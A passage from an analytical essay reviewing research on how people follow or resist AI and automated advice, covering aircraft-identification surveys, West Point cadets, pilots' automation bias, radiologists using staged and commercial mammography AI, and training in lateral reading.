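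After most answers, an adviser gave an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The description a participant saw and whether the advice was right were both random, which made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

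About half of the advice was therefore wrong, even when it came from an adviser described as extensively tested. No army would use such an inaccurate system, but the experiment needed plenty of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. The task could reveal only errors of commission, because participants could not correct an answer until they had received advice. The advice also identified the aircraft without giving reasons. In Jones and his colleagues' third experiment, a one-line message persuaded far fewer students than a conversation did, so the aircraft test may understate how readily people follow a chatbot that gives reasons for its advice.

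### Familiarity and changes of mind

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The participants were aged 18 to 93. They were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where the survey covered only city dwellers.

Each person's AI background score combined familiarity, knowledge and experience. Familiarity was their level of contact with AI, from never having heard of it to working in the field. Knowledge was their score on two quiz questions. Experience covered programming and the use of tools such as translation apps and voice assistants, including whether people realised that these used AI.

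Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from the AI, if they were average in other respects:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who know a little to be overconfident, because they think they understand AI but do not yet recognise its limits. They expected people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves, and draw on research into a "beginner's bubble" of overconfidence among people who have just started to learn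 something.

If they are right, growing up with AI assistants could worsen people's judgment before improving it. A teenager who uses an assistant every day but has never learned how it works might stay at the peak of the curve for years.

Age had almost no effect on whether people changed their answers. In the models that estimated the effect directly in percentage points, each extra year changed the chance of switching by less than 0.05 points, so a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old would differ by less than 2.5 points. In the raw figures, the 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice, the same as the whole sample.

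Skill at the task made more difference. People who had identified none of the practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five. That is sensible, since someone who can recognise the aircraft needs advice less.

### Why changing an answer is not an error

Raees and Papangelis object that counting switches does not show whether the advice was right. Someone who changes five wrong answers to right ones has the same switching rate as someone who changes five right answers to wrong ones. The measure also counts people who changed their answer after the AI had agreed with it, which does not suggest too much trust in AI.

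Switching rates alone therefore cannot show who is averse to AI, overconfident or well calibrated. Horowitz and Kahn read the 20% rate at the bottom of the overall scale as a sign of aversion and the 16% rate at the top as appropriate reliance. These labels come from the theory rather than the rates, because the rates alone would suggest that people at the top were more averse than people at the bottom.

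The downturn is also less certain than it looks in the table. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect background score of 1, which nobody achieved. For the highest actual score, about 0.9, the published coefficients give roughly 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The same coefficients put the peak of the overall curve at a score of about 0.42. At least three-quarters of the participants scored below that, so over the range where most people fell, the model predicts that switching rises with AI background. However, a plot of the raw averages peaks earlier, at around 0.22, which fits the theory better.

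Careless answers might produce a similar curve. Someone who clicks through a survey at random will tend to get a middling score for AI background, because some of the boxes they tick will earn points. They will also change their answer about half the time. The practice results suggest that quite a few participants weren't trying or hadn't understood the task. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, even though they had a clear view, unlimited time and feedback.

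Horowitz and Kahn report one result about accuracy, for people who had identified fewer than three practice aircraft correctly. When those with the least AI background changed their answer to match the AI, the change was an improvement about half the time, the same as if they had followed advice at random. Among those with the most AI background, it was an improvement nearly 70% of the time.

This is the study's best evidence that AI background improves calibration. But few people can have had both poor practice scores and a strong background in AI, so the 70% probably rests on a small number of decisions. The result could also have arisen without better calibration. There were only two possible answers, so whenever the AI contradicted a wrong answer, the AI was right. If a group made more mistakes at first, a larger share of the advice that contradicted it would be right, and a larger share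 of its changes would be improvements even if it followed the AI blindly.

### Knowing about AI and using it

Horowitz and Kahn's overall score adds together experience, familiarity and knowledge, which growing up with AI assistants would affect very differently. A child who talks to a voice assistant every day gains experience and perhaps familiarity, but not necessarily knowledge.

One quiz question asked people to select the correct statements about AI from a list. Another asked for the types of AI, and the intended answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which train a system on labelled examples, on unlabelled data and by reward, respectively. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions completely right, even though a large share of them must have used search engines or translation apps. The quiz is a narrow test, however. Someone could know that chatbots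 invent references without knowing the term "reinforcement learning", and knowing about the invented references would be much more useful when deciding what to believe.

Other studies suggest that using AI and knowing about it can have opposite effects on people. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned events and could ask an AI system for advice. Those who used generative AI more often in everyday life relied more on the system's advice. Many said they had never thought of using AI to plan an event, so general familiarity with AI tools seems to have made them more willing to accept help with a new task.

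People who know less about AI tend to be more open to it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found this in data from several countries and in six further studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. People with less knowledge were more likely to see AI as magical, and their openness did not come from thinking it more capable or more ethical. This is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's curve, in which the people who know least are the most wary.

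Not every study supports the finding of Tully and her co-authors. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey in four European countries in which people with higher AI literacy trusted health information from AI more. The two findings may be compatible, because a person who understands AI may find it less marvellous and still have good reason to trust it on a subject where it is usually right.

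If frequent use and low knowledge each make people more willing to accept AI answers, people who use AI constantly and know little about it would be the most willing. Growing up with assistants could easily produce that combination, unless someone also teaches children how the assistants work.

The effect of overconfidence on reliance also depends on what people are overconfident about. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own skill at the task tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. Horowitz and Kahn's theory concerns people who overestimate their understanding of AI, which would instead increase reliance. A confident young user may well rely too much on a chatbot for unfamiliar subjects and too little for favourite ones.

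### Cadets and their peers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with the 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the 2022 survey.

| | Civilians, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 36% | 59% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
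| AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same errors as a share of trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

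The last three rows cover only the first five aircraft, which participants could identify from what they saw.

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. Yet the two groups had almost identical scores for trust in AI, with the cadets slightly higher. On the questions that make up the score, cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and see benefits in it, but they were also more worried about its dangers and less impressed by its accuracy. The share of civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, it was seven points smaller. A single trust score averages these attitudes, so it can obscure the doubts that might make someone check an answer.

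The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the instructions said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was still being tested. For civilians the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, practically no difference. (These rates are about half of those in the paper's own summary tables, which give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians overall, and the paper does not explain why.)

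Kahn and her co-authors interpret the cadets' response as a sign of "justified confidence", which West Point tries to teach. In real life, it is sensible to listen more to a thoroughly tested system, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability, so a supplier who exaggerated its testing could presumably persuade them in the same way.

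### What the percentages count

The two sets of error rates differ mainly because they use different denominators. The lower rates come from 20 errors in 516 trials by cadets and 143 errors in 1,592 trials by civilians. These totals include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this kind of error. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets made their 20 errors in roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, or 8%, and the civilians made their 143 in roughly 796, or 18%. These rates are almost the same as the adjusted figures of 8.3% and 18.2%.

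The higher figures are the right measure of how people respond to bad advice, but they are still imprecise because the cadets made few errors. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

They may understate the cadets' advantage. Only someone who starts with the right answer can be led away from it, and the cadets probably started with it more often. If both groups were as accurate on these aircraft as on the practice ones, the cadets abandoned about 10% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the civilians about 35%. These estimates are rough because the timed aircraft were harder to see.

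The figures for correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did (44.4% against 45.1%). They say the counts cover cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the cadets should have had about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 516, so it appears to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start.

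That makes the 44.4% almost meaningless as a measure of aversion. The AI was right in roughly 258 trials, and the 44.4% represents the 229 of those in which the cadet did not switch. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets would have misidentified nearly nine in ten of these aircraft at first, after getting 77% right in practice. At 77% accuracy, they would have been wrong at first in only about 60 of the 258 trials, so in at least 170 of the 229 supposed rejections, the cadet would have been keeping an answer that was already right.

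The civilians' 45.1% has the same problem. Both figures are just below 50% because half the advice was right and most people kept their first answer. They do not show that the cadets rejected good advice as often as the civilians did, and the true rates could differ a great deal. The West Point results are therefore good evidence only of how often people accept wrong advice, which is one half of the acceptance gap. Someone who ignored all advice would score perfectly on that half.

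Comparing responses to the same advice from an AI and from a human is a fairer test of algorithm aversion. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. They seem to have been reluctant to take advice from anyone, not just from AI.

Soldiers reacted differently in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used to select targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, which was greater when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage and smaller when recommendations came with explanations. Some of this reluctance may have had nothing to do with accuracy, since an officer can believe that an AI system has identified a target correctly and still want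 a human to take responsibility for a strike that would kill civilians.

People may also behave differently in a war than in an experiment. A reader's comment on the same post quotes the study's reference to reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza. Its operators are said to have approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The people in the experiment knew their decisions were being studied, and they were under no pressure to get through a list of thousands.

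### Whether training explains the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the result as an effect of training. Horowitz was more cautious. He told Defense One that the study suggests training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. The paper leaves the cause open, though its conclusion refers to what "proper training and habituation" can achieve.

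There is a reasonable case that training helps. West Point made leadership alongside machines its academic theme for 2024–25 and tries to teach cadets to match their confidence in a system to the system's accuracy. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.28% of the original nine-country sample. They then made fewer errors than the civilians.

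However, nobody assigned the cadets to training or recorded how much each had received, and they differed from the civilians in many other ways. People who apply to West Point and are admitted may already be more careful or more sure of their own judgment. The cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from all nine countries in the original survey. The statistical model adjusted for attitudes to AI, AI background, practice score, age and sex, but not for country or subject of study.

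The cadets were also much better at the task. The difference between the groups remained after the model's adjustment for practice scores, which is evidence against skill as the whole explanation. But a practice score out of five is a crude measure of skill, because someone who guesses will get four or five right nearly one time in five. The civilians' scores varied only slightly more than they would have if everyone had guessed, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

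Experience in a job can help people resist bad AI advice, even if they have no special training in AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online as they made decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled both groups, but misled the tutors less overall. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the same questions, so the tutors' experience seems to have helped them mainly to resist the wrong suggestions. The tutors had no significant advantage when the AI gave its reasoning in text but did not highlight the relevant passages.

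Effort could matter as much as skill. The cadets had more reason to concentrate than members of an online survey panel, because the study took place at their own academy and the task resembled their future work. The civilians' practice score of 52% was again close to guessing, and the answers of someone who guesses at random will often match wrong advice even if that person doesn't trust it.

The two groups were also tested at different times. ChatGPT appeared between most or all of the civilians' interviews and the cadets' tests, and by 2025 any 22-year-old was likely to have come across a chatbot and heard about its mistakes. Kahn and her co-authors argue that the gap does not matter, because the aircraft task does not depend on technological knowledge and the average person has probably not learned much about AI since. Their third reason is that the most important difference between the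 groups is the cadets' training, but the comparison would need to establish that. They also acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that some of the cadets' stronger AI background is undoubtedly due to greater exposure since 2022.

AI background did not predict errors, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the training explanation. If the cadets did better because they had learned about AI, people in either group who knew more about it should have followed wrong advice less often. In the statistical model, the effect of AI background was close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction. Being at West Point was the only factor that made a significant difference.

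This does not rule out an effect of training. The model assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could miss a pattern in which errors first rise with AI background and then fall, as Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts. Training might also work by changing habits rather than by adding knowledge. A cadet can learn to check an identification against the guide before accepting it from anyone, without knowing what supervised learning is. But that would be training in how to make decisions, which West Point might have provided before AI was available.

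The curve fitted to the nine-country survey also doesn't help explain the cadets' results. Kahn and her co-authors suggest that the cadets had moved further along it towards good calibration, but the cadets' average background score of 0.41 is almost exactly where the curve peaks. It would therefore predict that they changed their answers more often than the civilians, when they actually did so much less often. The comparison is inexact, because the later study gave knowledge more weight in the score and added people's field of study.

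### What people of the same age can show

Kahn and her co-authors compared the cadets with people of about the same age. If they had used the public at large, the cadets' advantage might have come from youth. But most people in both groups were born within a few years of each other, around the turn of the century, and the two groups followed wrong advice at very different rates, so being born at that time was not enough to make someone good at resisting wrong AI advice.

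Greater familiarity with AI might be one reason the cadets did better than the civilians, since they had more AI background and had lived through nearly three more years of rapid change in AI. The lack of a link between AI background and errors counts against this, but the AI background score was not designed to measure how long people had used AI or whether they had used it as children. The cadets were already about 20 when ChatGPT appeared, so they did not grow up with it.

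The nine-country survey is more useful on age, because people from 18 to 93 did the same task at about the same time. How often they changed their answers barely differed by age. But a cohort effect in favour of the young could have cancelled out an age effect in favour of the old. Young and old people might also have changed their answers equally often but with different success.

A better comparison would use people tested in the same year. Researchers could test cadets in their first week at West Point and again shortly before they graduate, each time alongside American students of the same age at other selective universities. If the new cadets already followed less wrong advice than the other students, selection would explain at least part of the difference. If the gap appeared only during their years at West Point, something about the academy would be responsible, but showing that lessons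 about AI were the cause would require an experiment that assigned the training at random.

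## Pilots and radiologists at different levels of experience

West Point cadets are at the start of their careers, so their results can't show how decades in a job affect people's use of automated advice. Experiments with airline pilots and radiologists provide better evidence. Senior radiologists resisted wrong advice better than junior ones, but experience didn't appear to protect pilots much and may even have made some errors more likely. The results probably differ because the two jobs provide different kinds of experience.

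### A false fire warning

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, undergraduates in a simulated cockpit followed most of an automated aid's wrong instructions. They varied a great deal, with 23% following all six and only one student following none. They had practised for just ten minutes, however, so one might expect professionals to do better.

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, in scenarios that allowed errors of both omission and commission. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the warning system to announce a false engine fire, but reminded the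 pilots beforehand that five other indicators could reveal a fire.

Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Many of the pilots also misremembered what they had seen. They justified the shutdown by recalling several other signs of fire, none of which had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory. An investigator who relied on the pilots' accounts would have concluded that they had checked for other signs. People who evaluate human oversight could make the same mistake if they rely on overseers' accounts of how they reached a decision.

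The equipment seems to have mattered a lot. Aviation Today describes a separate study in which 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Both groups were pilots, so professional experience alone can't explain the difference.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they could not watch the instruments all the time, but real co-pilots have other duties too. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a parallel study of professional pilots working in pairs.

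A sense of responsibility was a better predictor of errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Among Mosier's pilots, those who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so these findings do not show that telling pilots they are responsible would make them check the automation more often.

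### How experience can mislead a pilot

Mosier writes that experience "can work against a pilot" in an electronic cockpit, because pilots may see what they expect to see. She first explains how pilots learn to judge the world outside the aircraft. A novice uses calculations and the view from the window to decide when to begin a descent. An experienced pilot can tell by looking out whether the situation is right. This intuition is fast and usually accurate, because a runway seen from the wrong height looks wrong.

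A display in the wrong mode may look almost exactly like one in the right mode. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg crashed into a mountain after its pilots apparently confused two modes. They seem to have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, for which the setting was "–33", but in the active mode that setting commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. To catch the error, they had to read the mode and work out what the number meant, because a practised glance would have shown nothing odd.

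Pilots can do this kind of analysis when they have time. Mosier describes an experiment in which pilots who saw conflicting information took longer, looked at more of the information and double-checked more often. When the researchers pressed them to diagnose the problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly and were less accurate, even though an expert's speed is normally an advantage.

In one of Mosier's studies, experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission. After thousands of uneventful flights, a pilot has good reason to expect another, which can make it harder to notice a failure that triggers no alert.

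In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This does not establish that experts and novices are equally prone to it. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of automation. Deliberately exposing people to failures may work better.

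### Twenty-seven radiologists and a staged AI

To measure that difference, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis.

For every mammogram, the screen displayed a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

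| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | 95% confidence interval when it was wrong | Smallest possible acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 10–29% | About 0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 17–33% | 6 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 34–57% | 28 points |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The gaps are minimums because a radiologist who missed the correct category may have chosen a third one instead of the one shown on the screen.

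On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 5.5 times on average, and the inexperienced ones between two and three times. The middle group did little better than the inexperienced one. When the suggestion was too high on the scale, however, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more biased towards it than the other two groups, with an average bias score of 4.0 against 2.4 and 1.2.

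When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would not see that some were much more easily misled by wrong suggestions than others. The difference might also go unnoticed in everyday results. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time and everyone responded as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced radiologists would be right in 78.5% of all cases and the very experienced in 81.6%.

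The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The confidence intervals suggest that their advantage over the inexperienced group was not just luck, but the group had only five members, who may not be typical of senior radiologists. Even they were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

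Everyone read every mammogram with a suggestion on the screen, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. The senior radiologists may have done better partly because they were better at reading mammograms, rather than better at judging the machine. The distinction matters for predicting who will cope with an unfamiliar AI system, because a radiologist who is good at mammograms may be no harder to mislead about something else than a less experienced one.

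*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, praises the comparison of how each reader did when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI was staged, and its errors were far more common than one would want in a hospital. Readers in a clinic would see fewer mistakes but might be less ready for them. The AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 cases, which gave the radiologists plenty of chances to become suspicious, yet most of them still went wrong on most of those 12. The staged mistakes may also have been easier or harder to spot than a real system's.

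### Other doctors

Experience had a similar effect on doctors diagnosing middle-ear infections. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) compared medical students with physicians using two indices. One measured how far the fictitious AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses, and the other measured how far people kept their own wrong diagnoses despite its help. A value above 1 on either index means that the harmful effect predominated.

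| Clinical experience | Misled by the AI | Kept own wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

This pattern is more informative than a fall in automation bias alone, because doctors who became more stubborn with age would also be misled less. The experienced doctors were less likely to adopt the AI's errors and more likely to accept its corrections, as we would expect if they were better calibrated. But differences in an index like this can have other causes. Men and women differed on the second index almost as much as students and the most experienced doctors did (1.2 for men and 0.82 for women), and the proportion of men and women may have varied with experience.

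The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes a comparison between radiologists and other physicians, who generally had less experience reading X-rays. The physicians trusted AI advice more and could not effectively filter out the inaccurate advice. The researchers suggested that when doctors see a diagnosis on the screen, they test it instead of searching for evidence from scratch. A doctor who only asks whether the image could show pneumonia may well find signs of it, and may never consider the alternatives. A radiologist with long practice at forming an independent view can presumably compare the suggestion with that view, much as numerate students could compare the altered calculator's answers with their own estimates.

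### When a real AI misses a cancer

A later study used a commercial AI product instead of a staged AI, so the mistakes were the product's own. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her team published it in *Radiology* in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the details. Ten readers assessed mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with AI prompts that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100, while cameras tracked their eyes.

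The final set had 60 cases. The AI had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had also marked something suspicious in 14 normal cases and nothing in the other six. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of those cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI, or about ten cancers, to 39% with it, or five or six. These misses are errors of omission, like those Skitka's students made.

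This comparison includes the unaided baseline that Dratsch's lacks. Its main weakness is that everyone read the cases first without AI and then with it. If readers remembered any of the cases, though, that should have made the second reading easier and the fall smaller.

The AI did less harm when it wrongly marked normal tissue than when it marked nothing. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases it had marked, up from 21% without AI. In one of these cases, the AI scored the marked areas at only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked a suspicious area fell from six of the ten to two. The low scores may have reassured some readers. The AI may also have made readers less inclined to recall patients for further tests, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity (the share of normal cases they cleared). In signal detection theory, that would be a change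 in response bias, without any improvement in telling cancers from normal tissue.

Chen and her team cite the eye-tracking results as evidence that readers scrutinised the images less when they had AI. In cases where the AI had missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Both differences were statistically significant but tiny. Over 25 seconds, readers would make 11 fixations instead of about 12. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain so many missed cancers by itself. Readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, or the averages may hide a larger change in how long they looked at the tumour itself.

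The study had ten readers, too few to show much about levels of experience. Its results do make it hard to attribute the findings of Dratsch and his co-authors entirely to their staged AI. In an accompanying editorial, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna urged particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, and called for research on how automation bias affects people who are still learning.

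### Why steady accuracy makes checking harder

In a review, Lyell and Coiera found that people tend to make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system, probably because of where they direct their attention. People busy with several tasks tend to watch whatever has recently needed watching. Periods of poor performance remind users to check a system, and may even teach them when to check. Users of a system that has worked perfectly for months get no such reminders and are likely to turn their attention elsewhere.

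This is often sensible, because people can show more automation bias and still let fewer mistakes through. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and its wary user catches 80 of the errors. Another is wrong in 10 of every 1,000, and its relaxed user catches two. The relaxed user misses 80% of the errors and the wary user misses 20%, but only eight errors get through instead of 20. The relaxed user still adds little protection, which is a problem if those eight errors are the serious ones.

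*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment by Lyell, Coiera and colleagues, found that prescription-checking software greatly reduced errors when its alerts were correct. But participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. The researchers had expected harder tasks and interruptions to worsen this automation bias, but neither did. Reducing workload may therefore not be enough to make people check a reliable system.

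Radiologists, like chatbot users, get few chances to learn from a reliable system's errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 30 of them show cancer, and the AI misses one cancer in ten. The radiologist will then read three mammograms a year with cancers the AI missed. If the radiologist misses one too, it may not be discovered until the patient has symptoms or returns for her next screening. After ten years and 50,000 mammograms, the radiologist will have had at most 30 chances to learn what the AI misses, and the manufacturer will probably have replaced the AI several times.

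### Experience in the task and experience with the machine

Airline pilots usually gain the two kinds of experience together. Someone with 10,000 hours in modern airliners has spent most of them flying with automation that nearly always worked. Those hours build both knowledge of flying and an expectation that the automation is right. That expectation could help explain Lee and See's finding that pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did.

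In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, the radiologists believed the AI was newly developed, so the senior ones had read more mammograms than the junior ones but had no more experience with that system. This makes the study a fairly clean test of experience in the task, and that experience helped. The pilot studies test experience with the task and the machine together, so habits acquired from using the machine may have offset any benefit from knowing the task.

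Other explanations are possible. A radiologist has to look at the image anyway, while a pilot has to interrupt other work to check five indicators. A cockpit warning also calls for quicker action than a mammogram, which can wait a minute. No experiment has given both professions the same kind of advice, so the evidence is consistent with the distinction between task and machine but doesn't prove it.

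Even experienced professionals may lose skills when a machine does much of their work. Inside Science describes a study by Stephen Casner's team in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while testers varied the level of automation and introduced failures. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, were more fragile and depended on how mentally engaged the pilots stayed during automated flight. Checking an AI system's output relies on thinking skills, so a senior professional who has relied on a machine in place of their own thinking for years may be less expert than their length of service suggests.

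People who grew up with AI assistants would start work with years of experience using AI but none in the task itself. When they first read mammograms, they would resemble the inexperienced group in Dratsch's study, but with expectations formed by thousands of mostly correct answers. They might also have learned a healthy suspicion of chatbots, but mammography systems fail in different ways, so knowing that chatbots invent references would not help them see a tumour that the software had not marked.

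People who grow up with AI assistants would gain experience in the task as they worked, but perhaps not the same experience as earlier generations. Most of the very experienced radiologists in 2023 had learned to read mammograms before today's AI systems existed. A child who was three when ChatGPT appeared could qualify as a radiologist in about 2050. By then, colleagues with 15 years of practice may have read nearly all their mammograms with AI, and it is unclear whether that experience would protect them against AI errors as well as reading without it would have.

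## Training people to check

In an afternoon, a teacher can show people mistakes that they might take years to encounter by using a reliable system. The West Point comparison could not show whether training works because the cadets were not randomly assigned to it. Other researchers have tested lessons in how to check a claim, lessons about how AI works and fails, and practice with a machine that makes mistakes. Lessons in checking had the clearest effect on people's behaviour. A short lesson about AI made students reject more of its right answers, with no clear effect on how many wrong ones they accepted.

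### How fact-checkers judge a website

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten were historians with doctorates, and 25 were first-year Stanford students who spent at least four hours a day online.

In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has a few hundred, but its website looks like that of a neutral professional body. In another task, participants evaluated an article that argued against raising the minimum wage. A public relations firm working for restaurants and hotels had created the site where it appeared, but neither the site nor the institute named as its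 sponsor mentioned the firm.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 23–60 | 39–69 | 18–19 |
| Judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging the minimum wage site, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced that site to the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

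Fifteen of the 25 students thought the breakaway College's site was more reliable than the Academy's, while every fact-checker chose the Academy's. Students liked the College's official-looking logo, clear layout and lack of adverts. Seven of the ten historians took the article's references as a sign that it was sound.

The fact-checkers succeeded through what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, leaving an unfamiliar page almost immediately to read about it in other sources. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the organisation's name and read about its origins on Wikipedia before returning to the article. Most of the historians and students read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by what its owners had put there.

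Neither hours online nor expertise in judging documents was enough to do well on these tasks. Age doesn't explain the results, because the fact-checkers ranged from 23 to 60 and all got full marks on the bullying task. They didn't need to know much about paediatrics, since anyone can look up who runs a website. But this was their daily work, and two of the three sites had a misleading appearance, so their advantage might be smaller on ordinary sites. They may also have been unusually suspicious before they became fact-checkers, so the method might not help others as much.

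### Teaching lateral reading

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested whether ordinary students could learn lateral reading. The 230 participants were first-year students in a civics course at a New York college with open admission. Four instructors each taught at least one class with lateral reading (136 students in total) and at least one without (94 students). The lessons took six class sessions and included three online assignments. Students practised looking for trusted coverage of a claim, finding the original version of a picture or article, and investigating whoever had published it.

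In week 10 of the course, everyone judged four items, some trustworthy and some not, and explained their verdicts. To get the top mark for an item, a student had to search beyond the original page and reach the right conclusion.

| Type of item | Top mark, taught | Top mark, not taught |
|---|---|---|
| News story that might be fake | 44% | 1% |
| Photograph | 29% | 1% |
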